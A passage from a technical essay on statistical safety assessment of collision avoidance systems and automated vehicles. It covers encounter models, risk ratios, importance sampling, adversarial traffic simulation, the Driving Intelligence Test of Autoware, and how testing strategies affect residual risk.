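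*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts build a model of this kind. They find the encounters in the radar tracks, extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fit a joint distribution that keeps the relations among them, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. The distribution usually takes the form of two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network links each variable to the few others it directly depends on, and holds a table of probabilities for each link. One network gives the starting state of the two aircraft, and the other gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. To generate an encounter, a program draws a starting state from the first network and uses the second to move the aircraft forward step by step.

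These networks are a compromise between assuming the variables are independent and estimating every combination of their values. For aircraft not under air traffic control, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a network with no links, which has 16 parameters to estimate, with a fully linked one, which has 7,651,840. The radar data best supported a network with 9,296. Earlier modellers had mostly chosen the links by judgement.

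The form of a model can also exclude difficult cases. Earlier encounter models let an aircraft change its vertical motion only once per encounter, so it could begin to descend but could not then climb. The radar tracks often showed several changes. Repeated changes are hard for a collision avoidance system because its tracking lags behind the other aircraft's motion, so the older models left out some of the encounters in which the system was most likely to fail.

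Analysts run the generated encounters twice, with and without the avoidance system, and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten. The result is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = θ with the system / θ without it

where θ is the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk.

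Espindle and colleagues used 500,000 generated encounters to estimate a ratio of 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1 when both aircraft have it and both pilots follow its instructions. The ratio rises to 9.61% if one pilot does not respond, and it is 12.29% if the other aircraft has no such system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the International Civil Aviation Organization's limits for equivalent systems as 4% against equipped aircraft and 18% against unequipped ones.

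A ratio is less sensitive than an absolute rate to some errors in the distribution. If a model generates twice as many dangerous encounters of every kind as really occur, both values of θ double and the ratio stays the same. The number of encounters per flight hour, which was seven times higher in the US data than in a European study, also cancels out of the ratio, but an absolute rate depends on it. Multiplying Espindle and colleagues' figures of 0.0163 encounters per flight hour and 0.0030 near collisions per encounter gives one near collision in about 20,000 flight hours without TCAS.

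The mix of encounters affects the risk ratio, even though the ratio is designed for comparisons. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the US encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe. TCAS is less accurate when aircraft manoeuvre vertically, and Espindle and colleagues found that the US encounter model gave lower risk ratios than the European one. The same equipment therefore looks more effective over the US.

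Encounter models also depend on how the traffic is controlled. A controller who warns one or both pilots makes the two flight paths depend on each other, so the analyst has to generate them together. For two aircraft flying visually without such help, Kochenderfer and colleagues treat the paths as independent and combine tracks at random. Gliders and balloons are harder to model because radar doesn't give the altitude of an aircraft without a transponder. New types of aircraft may have no tracks to draw on. Katz and colleagues say modellers must then rely on expert knowledge, and *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) proposes open data as a source for drones.

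### Simulated traffic

Road traffic involves more vehicles than an air encounter, but researchers generate it in much the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the probability of a stretch of simulated driving as

P(x) = P(s(0)) ∏ P(u(k) | s(k))

Here s(k) is the state at time step k, meaning the position, speed and heading of every vehicle, including the car under test. The term u(k) stands for the other vehicles' actions at that step, and P(s(0)) is the probability of the starting state. The symbol ∏ means the product of the probabilities for all the steps. The formula assumes that drivers respond only to the present state, not to what happened before it. Michigan calls the resulting simulation a *naturalistic driving environment*.

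The other drivers react to the car under test because the state includes it. The tester fixes the probabilities of their actions in advance, but not the actions themselves. The simulation can therefore reproduce how a car's own driving changes the situations it encounters, which recordings of human driving would miss.

A model that reproduces ordinary driving may still get the number of crashes wrong, because the recordings it learns from contain so few. The Michigan group therefore adds human errors to its simulation, starting from research that attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. At every step, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. This can produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

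They then tune the error probabilities. They estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash and multiply its probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, choosing the factors that bring the simulated crash types closest to the recorded statistics. The calculation assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes, which is only roughly true for small changes. So they rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the adjustment until the crash types settle close to the statistics.

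*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Michigan simulator in more detail. Each kind of misbehaviour has a condition that triggers it, a behaviour that follows and a probability. For instance, a rear-end conflict might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 metres per second slower. The simulator can combine known kinds of misbehaviour in unexpected ways, but because developers write the rules, it may lack kinds that nobody has written down.

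To check the simulation, Liu and colleagues ran it on a model of Mcity, the university's test site. It produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021, a difference of about 2%. The mix of crash types and road layouts also resembled Ann Arbor's records. However, the group had already tuned the error probabilities to crash statistics, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights, and they acknowledge that reproducing human driving over long periods remains difficult.

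Even a perfect match in the total would leave much of p(x) undetermined, because many different distributions give the same average hazard for human drivers. Suppose human drivers hit one pedestrian in 1,000, whether the pedestrian is crossing a dark road or stepping out from behind a parked van. A simulation could then swap the frequencies of these two scenarios without changing the human crash rate or the share of crashes that involve pedestrians. But an autonomous car might hit one pedestrian in 10,000 on the dark road, where its laser sensors work well, and one in 100 beside the van. Its crash rate in these scenarios could therefore vary by a factor of up to 100, depending on how common each one is. A more demanding check would compare the simulation with data not used to tune it, such as recorded near misses or crashes in another city.

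### Lists with assigned frequencies

Without enough recordings or a usable simulation, experts can list the scenarios and assign each one a frequency. The exposure classes in ISO 26262 work roughly this way. De Gelder and colleagues explain that E4 covers situations that are almost certain to arise during a single drive. E3, E2 and E1 are each about ten times less likely than the class above, and E0 covers situations too unlikely to be considered credible.

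Such classes are useful for deciding which hazards need the most attention, but they are coarse for calculating an average. If an expert puts the example car's pedestrian scenarios one class too high, the calculated average hazard is more than five times the correct value. Experts also have little experience of the rarest situations, so their judgement is likely to be least reliable there.

A regulation can also determine which scenarios count. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving systems, requires a system to avoid "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. De Gelder and colleagues describe a method by Nakamura and others for deciding what is foreseeable. The method fits a separate curve to each parameter, assumes that the parameters are independent, and treats the range that contains 99% of the distribution as foreseeable.

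This gives manufacturers a clear list of what to test, but the list can leave out most of the hazard. In the cut-in example, the dangerous gaps are the shortest 0.001%. If the method excludes the shortest 0.5% and longest 0.5% of gaps, all of the car's average hazard in cut-ins comes from outside the foreseeable range. That range may be a reasonable limit on a manufacturer's legal duty, since some of the crashes outside it may be unavoidable, but it can't replace p(x) in the average.

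### Doing without frequencies

Some methods describe only the operational domain, which is not enough to calculate an average. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) builds a domain from recorded conditions by drawing a region around the data points. The method merges repeated records and keeps the number of visits only for reference, so a condition that a system met once affects the region's shape as much as one it met 10,000 times. This suits the method's purpose of determining whether a system is inside its domain.

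In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose measuring safety without using how often each scenario occurs. They set a range for every parameter, and these ranges together define a space of possible scenarios. They then estimate the share of that space in which the car gets into danger. A scenario counts as dangerous if the time to collision (how long until two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) falls to a set threshold. They can estimate this share by drawing scenarios evenly from the whole space and counting the dangerous ones.

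The method does not need a large collection of driving data. It draws every scenario with equal probability, so rare ones come up as often as common ones. Zhou and colleagues intend the result for comparing cars, and acknowledge that it is not a crash rate and that it counts some dangers no car could avoid.

But leaving out the frequencies amounts to assuming that all parameter values are equally common, and that assumption changes with the choice of parameters. Suppose an analyst compares two cars that follow another vehicle at speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second and gaps from 5 to 100 metres. Car A is unsafe only at 10 to 20 metres per second with a gap under 20 metres, and Car B only at 30 to 40 metres per second with a gap under 25 metres. The analyst can describe each gap in metres, or in seconds by dividing the distance by the following car's speed.

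| | Unsafe share, gap in metres | Unsafe share, gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Car B | 7.0% | 4.4% |

Car A ranks as safer in metres and car B in seconds, although the cars, roads and scenarios are the same. The ranking changes because one metre is a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second but a fortieth of a second at 40, so measuring in seconds gives slow driving a larger part of the space. Changing from metres to feet would not change the ranking, because it stretches the whole space evenly. A crash rate stays the same when the analyst changes the parameters, because the density p(x) changes with them and every set of scenarios keeps the same probability.

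The result also depends on the ranges. If the analyst allows gaps of up to 200 metres instead of 100, car A's unsafe share in metres falls from 5.3% to 2.6%, because the wider range adds safe scenarios.

Zhou and colleagues argue, in what they call Theorem 1, that their method and crash rates give approximately the same ranking for highly automated cars. A comparison of two cars depends only on the scenarios in which one is safe and the other isn't. If these scenarios are all about equally probable, weighting them by probability makes little difference. They expect the probabilities to be about equal for good cars, because the scenarios that separate two of them are few and mostly improbable.

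This does not follow, because two improbable scenarios can still differ greatly in probability. If one car's failure region is twice as large as another's, but the scenarios in it are 100 times less likely, that car looks twice as dangerous by volume but crashes one fiftieth as often. To know whether the condition holds, an analyst would need at least a rough idea of the frequencies that the method was meant to do without.

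### Severity as a percentile

Percentiles avoid part of the problem with units. A gap that is shorter than 90% of comparable gaps is still shorter than 90% of them in metres, in feet or on any other scale that keeps the gaps in the same order. *How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses percentiles to define how severe a scenario is. Unlike the volume-based method, it uses recorded traffic as the standard of comparison.

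They measure severity by *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another reaching it. A one-second interval may be extreme in light traffic and ordinary in dense traffic, so they rank each outcome against those that could naturally have followed from the same history, meaning the vehicles' movements over about the previous second. If a tester requests the 90th percentile of severity, for example, the software estimates the distribution of intervals for that history, finds the interval that only 10% of natural outcomes would fall below, and generates about seven seconds of traffic to match it.

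In tests on highD, a collection of recorded motorway traffic, the generated scenarios came within five percentage points of the request in 98.75% of 1,440 cases. This shows close agreement with the estimated distribution, which may differ from real traffic. Because each recorded history has only one outcome, the researchers have to estimate the other possible outcomes by pooling many histories.

The method lets a tester choose scenarios of graded difficulty and state, as a percentile, how unusual each one is given its history. To turn these percentiles into p(x), an assessor would also need to know how often each history occurs. The tolerance is far too wide for the most dangerous events. Any result from the 85th to the 95th percentile counts as fulfilling a request for the 90th, but a one-in-100,000 cut-in gap lies at the 99.999th percentile.

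## How can rare hazards be estimated with a feasible number of tests?

Drawing n scenarios at random from the operational distribution estimates θ with a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing this by θ gives the relative error, which for small θ is about

1/√(nθ)

The precision depends only on the expected number of crashes, nθ. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100/θ scenarios. The example car has a θ of 2.09 × 10⁻⁶, so it would need about 48 million scenarios, or 91 years of driving at 60 scenarios an hour. Halving the car's crash rate would double the number of scenarios needed.

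### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by oversampling dangerous scenarios and then correcting for it. Let q(x) be the test distribution, the probability with which the tester draws scenario x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the formula for average hazard leaves its value unchanged:

θ = ∫ h(x) p(x) dx = ∫ h(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of h(x)p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q(x). The tester can therefore estimate θ from n such scenarios as

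θ̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the scenario's *weight*. If the tester draws a scenario 1,000 times as often as it occurs, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash, which cancels the oversampling. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, provided only that q(x) is above zero wherever a crash can happen.

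Suppose the tester splits the tests equally among the example's three scenario types and keeps the natural mix of gaps and speeds within each type. If qᵢ is the share of tests given to type i, the variance of a single weighted result is about Σ pᵢ²θᵢ/qᵢ, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 12.4 million tests. The table shows what the tester could expect from these tests.

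| Scenario type | Weight, pᵢ/qᵢ | Expected crashes | Crashes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Cut-in | 0.30 | 41 | 12.4 |
| Pedestrian on the road | 0.0003 | 41,000 | 12.4 |

The weighted crashes add up to about 26, and dividing by 12.4 million tests gives 2.09 × 10⁻⁶, the correct average. But the number of tests has fallen only from 48 million to about 12 million. The tester now sees far more pedestrian crashes than the estimate needs, while crashes in the other two types are still rare. Even the best split, with about 47% of tests on following, 52% on cut-ins and under 2% on pedestrians, would take 8.5 million tests.

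Larger reductions in the number of tests require changing the mix within each type. In the cut-in example, the cut-ins that lead to a crash are those with a gap under two metres, which make up one in 100,000. Estimating the crash probability to within 10% therefore takes ten million natural cut-ins, but only 100 tests if half of them have gaps that short.

### The ideal test distribution

The best q(x) would make h(x)p(x)/q(x) the same number for every scenario the tester draws, because the estimate would then have no random error at all. This requires q(x) to be proportional to p(x)h(x). Since probabilities must add up to one, the ideal distribution is

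q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/θ

For the cut-ins, q* draws only gaps under two metres, in their natural proportions. Every test then ends in a crash and has a weight of 10⁻⁵, so a single test gives the exact crash probability.

The tester cannot use q* because its formula contains θ and the score h(x) of every scenario, which the tests are meant to measure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found a similar circularity in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, where the ideal score for steering a language model towards a rare output already contains the probability they wanted to estimate. In practice, testers replace h(x) with a guess.

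A rough guess can be good enough when the scenario is simple. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used a large collection of recorded driving to model human lane changes, then simulated how an automated car responded to them. Importance sampling reduced the driving needed to estimate the crash rate from the equivalent of 47.1 million miles of natural driving to 4,020 miles, a factor of about 11,700.

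Longer drives are much harder, because every decision by every nearby vehicle is another variable. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite a lower limit on the variance of a single weighted result:

σ² ≥ θ²(e^D − 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tester's q(x) is from q*(x). It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the variance grows exponentially. A 20-second drive among eight vehicles that each make one decision a second has 160 decisions. If each decision adds 0.05 to D, an estimate with a 10% error takes at least 300,000 tests. For a 40-second drive, the minimum is about 890 million.

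### Altering one vehicle at a time

Feng and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, avoided this growth by altering very few decisions in their simulation. They changed one vehicle's behaviour at selected moments and left most traffic to behave naturally, because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries from motor vehicle crashes. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) writes the resulting test distribution as q(x) = q(x_c)p(x₋c), where x_c stands for the few critical variables and x₋c for all the others.

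The result is a *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*. It starts from the simulated natural traffic described in the previous section and repeats the same procedure at every time step (one second in the 2021 study).

First, the program lists what each nearby vehicle could do next. In the study there were 33 options: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. For each manoeuvre u in the current state s, the program looks up the natural probability P(u|s) and estimates the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the car under test, P(A|s,u). Their product is the manoeuvre's *criticality*:

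V(u|s) = P(u|s) × P(A|s,u)

This follows the ideal distribution, but uses an estimated crash chance instead of the true score. Most manoeuvres have a criticality of zero because they are either impossible or harmless.

Testers treat the car as a black box, so they can only estimate its crash chance. They calculate it using a *surrogate model*, a simpler driver that stands in for the car. Feng and colleagues built theirs from two standard formulas, one for following another vehicle and one for changing lanes. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work out which car-following states eventually lead to a crash. This took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

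Next, the program adds up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres to get a total, C(s), and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, all vehicles continue to behave naturally. Otherwise the program draws the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from

q(u|s) = εP(u|s) + (1 − ε)V(u|s)/C(s)

With probability ε the vehicle behaves naturally, and with probability 1 − ε the program chooses among its manoeuvres in proportion to their criticality.

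In an example with invented probabilities, a van in the next lane might have three options, and the tester might set ε to 0.5.

| Van's manoeuvre | Natural probability | Estimated crash chance | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Cuts in with a wide gap | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.337 | 0.029 |
| Cuts in with a tight gap | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.168 | 0.0006 |

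The tight cut-in is almost 1,700 times as common in the tests as in natural traffic. Each wide cut-in is much less dangerous, but wide cut-ins still make up more of the tests because they are so much more common in natural traffic.

The program records the weight P(u|s)/q(u|s) each time it alters a vehicle's behaviour, and multiplies these weights along the state sequence. If the van cuts in tightly at one moment and a second vehicle with the same probabilities stays in its lane at another, the run's weight is 0.0006 × 2, or 0.0012. Unaltered decisions have a weight of 1, so they don't change the product. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

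Feng and colleagues tried this on a simulated motorway with two driving programs, one built from driving formulas and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Each test was a 400-metre drive, and they counted how many tests it took for the confidence interval to fall within 30% of the estimate. For the first program, it took 43.9 million tests in natural traffic and 87,400 in the adversarial environment. For the second, it took 141 million and 23,200. The adversarial environment altered fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres, yet 4.6% of the second program's tests there ended in a crash. After weighting, the rates of five crash types matched those in natural traffic to within the precision of the test.

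*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed sampling formula with a neural network that learns when to make a vehicle behave dangerously. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because too few moments in the training data were informative. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. They also derived the training reward from the variance of the crash estimate, so the network loses reward for crashes with large weights.

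They reported speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. In their basic experiment, again with 400-metre drives, the number of tests fell from 190 million to an average of 91,000. The raw crash rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, against 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic, and after weighting the two agreed. The comparison used 234 million natural runs, which at that rate would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the agreement can only be checked to within a standard error of about 16%.

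### The Driving Intelligence Test

The largest published use of the method on a complete driving program is the Driving Intelligence Test, which Liu and colleagues reported in October 2026. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driving without human supervision. The domain was daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

The test runs in TeraSim, which controls the traffic and exchanges data with the driving software repeatedly during a run. Sun and colleagues describe a crash that shows why continuous driving is useful. A vehicle cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a complete stop, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. If an aggressive cut-in and an inattentive driver behind each had a natural probability of one in 1,000, the combination would occur about once in a million opportunities. The simulator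 can raise both probabilities, so it produces such sequences much sooner.

Each run of the Driving Intelligence Test is one lap of the simulated Mcity site, which has junctions, traffic lights and roundabouts. The run ends early if the car crashes. The other vehicles start in different places and behave differently on each lap. Liu and colleagues carried out about 3,500 runs in 936 hours of computing.

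Autoware's estimated crash rate is 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the Michigan rate for human drivers, which is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. The runs also exposed faults in the software. When another vehicle edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its route and then got stuck, which its developers have since fixed. It also failed to give way to aggressive drivers when it had priority, and stopped for crossing vehicles that faced a red light.

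The testers gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects instead of sensor data, so the crash rate reflects its planning but not its perception. They later ran the same software in a real Lincoln on the physical track among simulated vehicles, again without testing perception. They observed similar kinds of crashes but did not attempt a full set of measurements.

The crash rate of a car this unsafe is also easy to estimate. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain random sampling would reach a 10% standard error after about 33,000 simulated miles, which is feasible. Simulating those miles would provide a direct check on the weighted estimate. Importance sampling matters most for a car as safe as a human driver, for which plain sampling would take about 33 million miles.

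The crash rates in the October 2026 paper were published earlier. The group published different figures in March 2025 and revised them two months later.

| | March 2025 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | about 6,000 | about 3,500 | about 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware, crashes per mile | 4.16 × 10⁻³ | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 3.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Human drivers, crashes per mile | 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
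| Ratio | about 2,200 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Most of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark. The March figure is close to the US average of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the group's 2023 paper, while the later one is the Michigan rate. The drop in Autoware's own rate is harder to explain. The group probably reanalysed the same runs, since the computing time is identical. In the May version, Liu and colleagues count only "effective" runs, excluding those in which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. That rule could account for the missing 2,500 runs.

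If so, the revised figure is a crash rate for the runs in which Autoware kept working. On a public road, a car stuck in a roundabout is also a hazard, because another driver may hit it. An assessor would want to know how many runs the rule removed and what happened in them.

The May version also shows that the test modifies the 2021 sampling formula. The testers multiply the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. The maximum is higher at junctions because crashes are much more common there than at roundabouts. A collision with a natural probability of 10⁻⁵ would therefore get a probability of 0.03 at a junction and 0.01 at a roundabout. Liu and colleagues call the multiplier ε, but it is different from the ε in the 2021 formula, which lies between 0 and 1.

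### How a weighted estimate can go wrong

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the test once. Suppose the example car also crashes in cut-ins whenever a low sun dazzles its camera. Such glare occurs in one cut-in in 100,000, as often as a gap under two metres, so the true crash probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The surrogate model has no camera and predicts crashes only at short gaps. The tester therefore draws half of the cut-ins from the short gaps and half from the natural distribution (ε = 0.5).

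After 1,000 tests, the tester has seen about 500 short-gap crashes, each with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the tests included a dazzled camera, in which case the estimate is about 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 3%. If one test did include a dazzled camera, that single crash would have a weight of 2 and would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻³, 100 times the true value. These errors average out over many repetitions, but no single repetition is likely to be close to the true value. Reducing the true standard error to 10% would take about five million tests, the same as plain random sampling.

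If the tester had set ε to zero, the dazzled camera would never have appeared, however many tests were run. Keeping ε above zero ensures that every manoeuvre in the natural traffic model can still occur. It also limits the damage when the surrogate is wrong, but uses more tests on ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The program built from formulas needed the fewest tests at 0.5, and the one trained by reinforcement learning at 0.3. They recommend 0.5 as a compromise, since the best value depends on how well the surrogate matches the car.

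A mismatch is likely when the surrogate drives like a human and the car does not. Liu and colleagues base their crash probabilities on human driving behaviour. A human driver would probably not get stuck because another vehicle edged slightly into a roundabout, so this kind of surrogate would give that manoeuvre little or no criticality. Testers can improve the surrogate with results from earlier versions of the same car, but a new version may have new faults.

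Long drives make large weights more likely. With an ε of 0.5, each altered manoeuvre can at most double a run's weight, so ten can multiply it by up to 1,024. The 2021 environment altered about six manoeuvres per mile, so a 400-metre test had only one or two. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where small mismatches at each word accumulate over a long text.

A tester can look for dominant weights by calculating the *effective sample size* of the crashes:

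(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If 100 crashes all have the same weight, the result is 100. If one has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have weights of 0.001, the result is about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one crash. But the calculation uses only the weights of crashes that occurred in the tests, so in the example of the dazzled camera it would usually give about 500 and would not reveal a problem.

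Feng and colleagues encountered this kind of error in their 2023 study. In one version of the training, the network learned from traffic it controlled. The crash rate during training rose, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated the car's true crash rate. They found the error by comparing the estimate with a result from natural traffic. For a very safe car, that comparison would take too much testing. A tester could instead compare the two methods on near misses, which are common enough to count in natural traffic. Agreement on near misses would not rule out a fault that causes crashes without them.

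The error bar is least informative when the tester sees no crashes at all. The estimate and its calculated standard error are then both zero. With plain random sampling, the 3/θ rule still gives an upper bound of 3/n at 95% confidence. With importance sampling, a crash that did not appear might have had a large weight. If M is the largest weight any scenario can have, the bound becomes

θ ≤ 3M/n

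M can never be below 1, because a test distribution that samples some scenarios more often must sample others less often. With an ε of 0.5 and one altered manoeuvre per run, M can be as high as 2, so 1,000 tests without a crash guarantee only that θ is below 0.006, compared with 0.003 for plain sampling. Claiming a lower figure after no crashes depends on the surrogate having identified the scenarios in which the car would crash.

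## Is it better to sample typical operation or to seek out hard scenarios?

The better choice depends on what the tests are for. To estimate how much risk remains in a finished car, testers need to sample scenarios from typical operation, or sample others and weight the results to correct for the difference, as in importance sampling. Hard scenarios are often better for finding faults to repair, but they can also lead testers to faults that hardly matter on the road.

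Software engineers call the search for faults *debug testing* and the assessment of a finished product *acceptance testing*. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares them to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat whatever is going badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner can drive alone. The number of mistakes in lessons poorly predicts how often the learner will make them later, because it depends on what the instructor chose to practise.

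### Why full coverage gives no failure rate

Testers often use coverage to decide when to stop testing. De Gelder and colleagues review measures that count how many predefined states a car has reached, how many features of the domain appear in the tests, or what share of the units in the car's neural network the tests have activated. Some researchers want the measure to be a percentage that can realistically reach 100%. This requirement rules out counting miles, which have no upper limit, and counting failures, since nobody knows how many there are to find.

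The meaning of 100% coverage depends on the list of what must be covered. One of the measures checks each parameter separately, so if speed and gap each have ten intervals, ten tests can cover every interval of both while trying only 10 of the 100 combinations.

Even a thorough list of scenarios doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose a catalogue has 100 scenario types, ordinary following makes up 90% of a car's driving, and the car passes ten randomly drawn tests of each type. Those 1,000 tests cover the whole catalogue, but a car that fails in 26% of following scenarios still has a 5% chance of passing all ten following tests. At 95% confidence, the average hazard θ could therefore be as high as 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.23. If the car had instead passed 1,000 scenarios drawn from the operational distribution, the limit would be about 0.003. To get an average hazard from results by type, an assessor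 has to use the weighted sum Σ θᵢpᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in type i and pᵢ is that type's share of driving.

### Which method leaves the safer car?

A tester who repairs faults wants to know how safe the car will be afterwards. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini compared testing methods by the failure probability that remains after repairs. Zhao and colleagues have since applied their model to driving.

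In the simplest version, a car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q_f of the scenarios it meets in operation. (This is a single number, unlike the test distribution q(x).) A tester runs t scenarios drawn from the operational distribution and repairs the fault if it appears. The probability that it never appears is (1 − q_f)ᵗ. In that case the risk stays at q_f, and otherwise it falls to zero. The expected risk after testing is therefore

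q_f(1 − q_f)ᵗ

If the tester instead uses targeted scenarios that each reveal the fault with probability d, the expected risk is

q_f(1 − d)ᵗ

Targeted testing makes the car safer than sampling typical operation does if d is greater than q_f. The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical faults, with 3,000 tests of either kind.

| Fault | q_f | d | Expected risk after operational tests | Expected risk after targeted tests |
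|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes too late when a cut-in leaves a very short gap | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The targeted tests include many aggressive cut-ins but few bridges, because nobody expected bridges to be difficult. They have a 95% chance of exposing the short-gap fault, which operational tests would almost certainly miss. But if the car has both faults, targeted testing leaves about 15 times as much risk as operational testing, because it usually misses the fault that causes most of the failures.

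The model counts all failures equally, although a needless stop under a bridge usually does less harm than a collision. Frankl and colleagues suggest grouping failures by severity and applying the model to each group separately. The model also assumes that testers notice every failure, and that every repair works and adds no new faults.

The better choice also depends on what each test costs. When q_f and d are small, targeted testing is better if d times the number of targeted tests the budget allows is greater than q_f times the number of operational tests it allows. If a targeted test costs 50 times as much as an operational one, targeted testing is better only if each test is more than 50 times as likely to reveal the fault.

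### Equal effort across scenario types

Testers who use a catalogue of scenario types are tempted to give every type the same number of tests. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, so that each type gets 100, and draws the scenarios within each type in their natural proportions.

If a fault causes a failure in one cut-in in 1,000, those 100 tests have only a 10% chance of revealing it. Cut-ins make up about a tenth of the example car's scenarios, so 10,000 operational tests would include about 1,000 of them and have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. The equal split does worse here because it uses more of its tests on scenario types where this fault cannot appear. It does much better for a fault that causes a failure in one pedestrian scenario in 100, with a 63% chance of revealing it. Operational testing would have only a 1% chance, because it would include only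 about one pedestrian scenario.

With 100 types, an equal split therefore helps to find faults in types that make up less than 1% of driving and makes it harder to find faults in more common ones. (A slip in Zhao and colleagues' text names the wrong winner for common types, but their inequality agrees with the 1998 paper.)

### When a car has many faults

When a car has several faults, finding more of them does not necessarily make it safer. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing faults that almost never cause failures in use.

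In one example, a program has one large fault that causes a failure in 1 use in 100, and five small faults that each cause a failure in 1 use in 1,000. The total failure probability is 0.015 and the target is 0.01. A debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each fault, with a 50% chance of revealing each small fault and a 1% chance of revealing the large one. These tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for six operational tests, which are sampled from typical use. But meeting the target requires repairing either the large fault or all five small ones, and the debug tester has a 4% chance of achieving that, compared with 6% for the operational tester.

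The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another example with 20 faults, targeted testing soon finds the largest one and leaves less risk than operational testing after 400 tests. Operational testing catches up after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, it has reduced the expected failure probability to 0.0007, while targeted testing is still at 0.0019 because it is very unlikely to find the other faults. To switch methods at the right time, a tester would need to know which faults remained.

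Neither method is always better. Frankl and colleagues recommend that large organisations measure how well their testers' chosen scenarios perform compared with operational ones, since testers' confidence in their intuition is not good evidence.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

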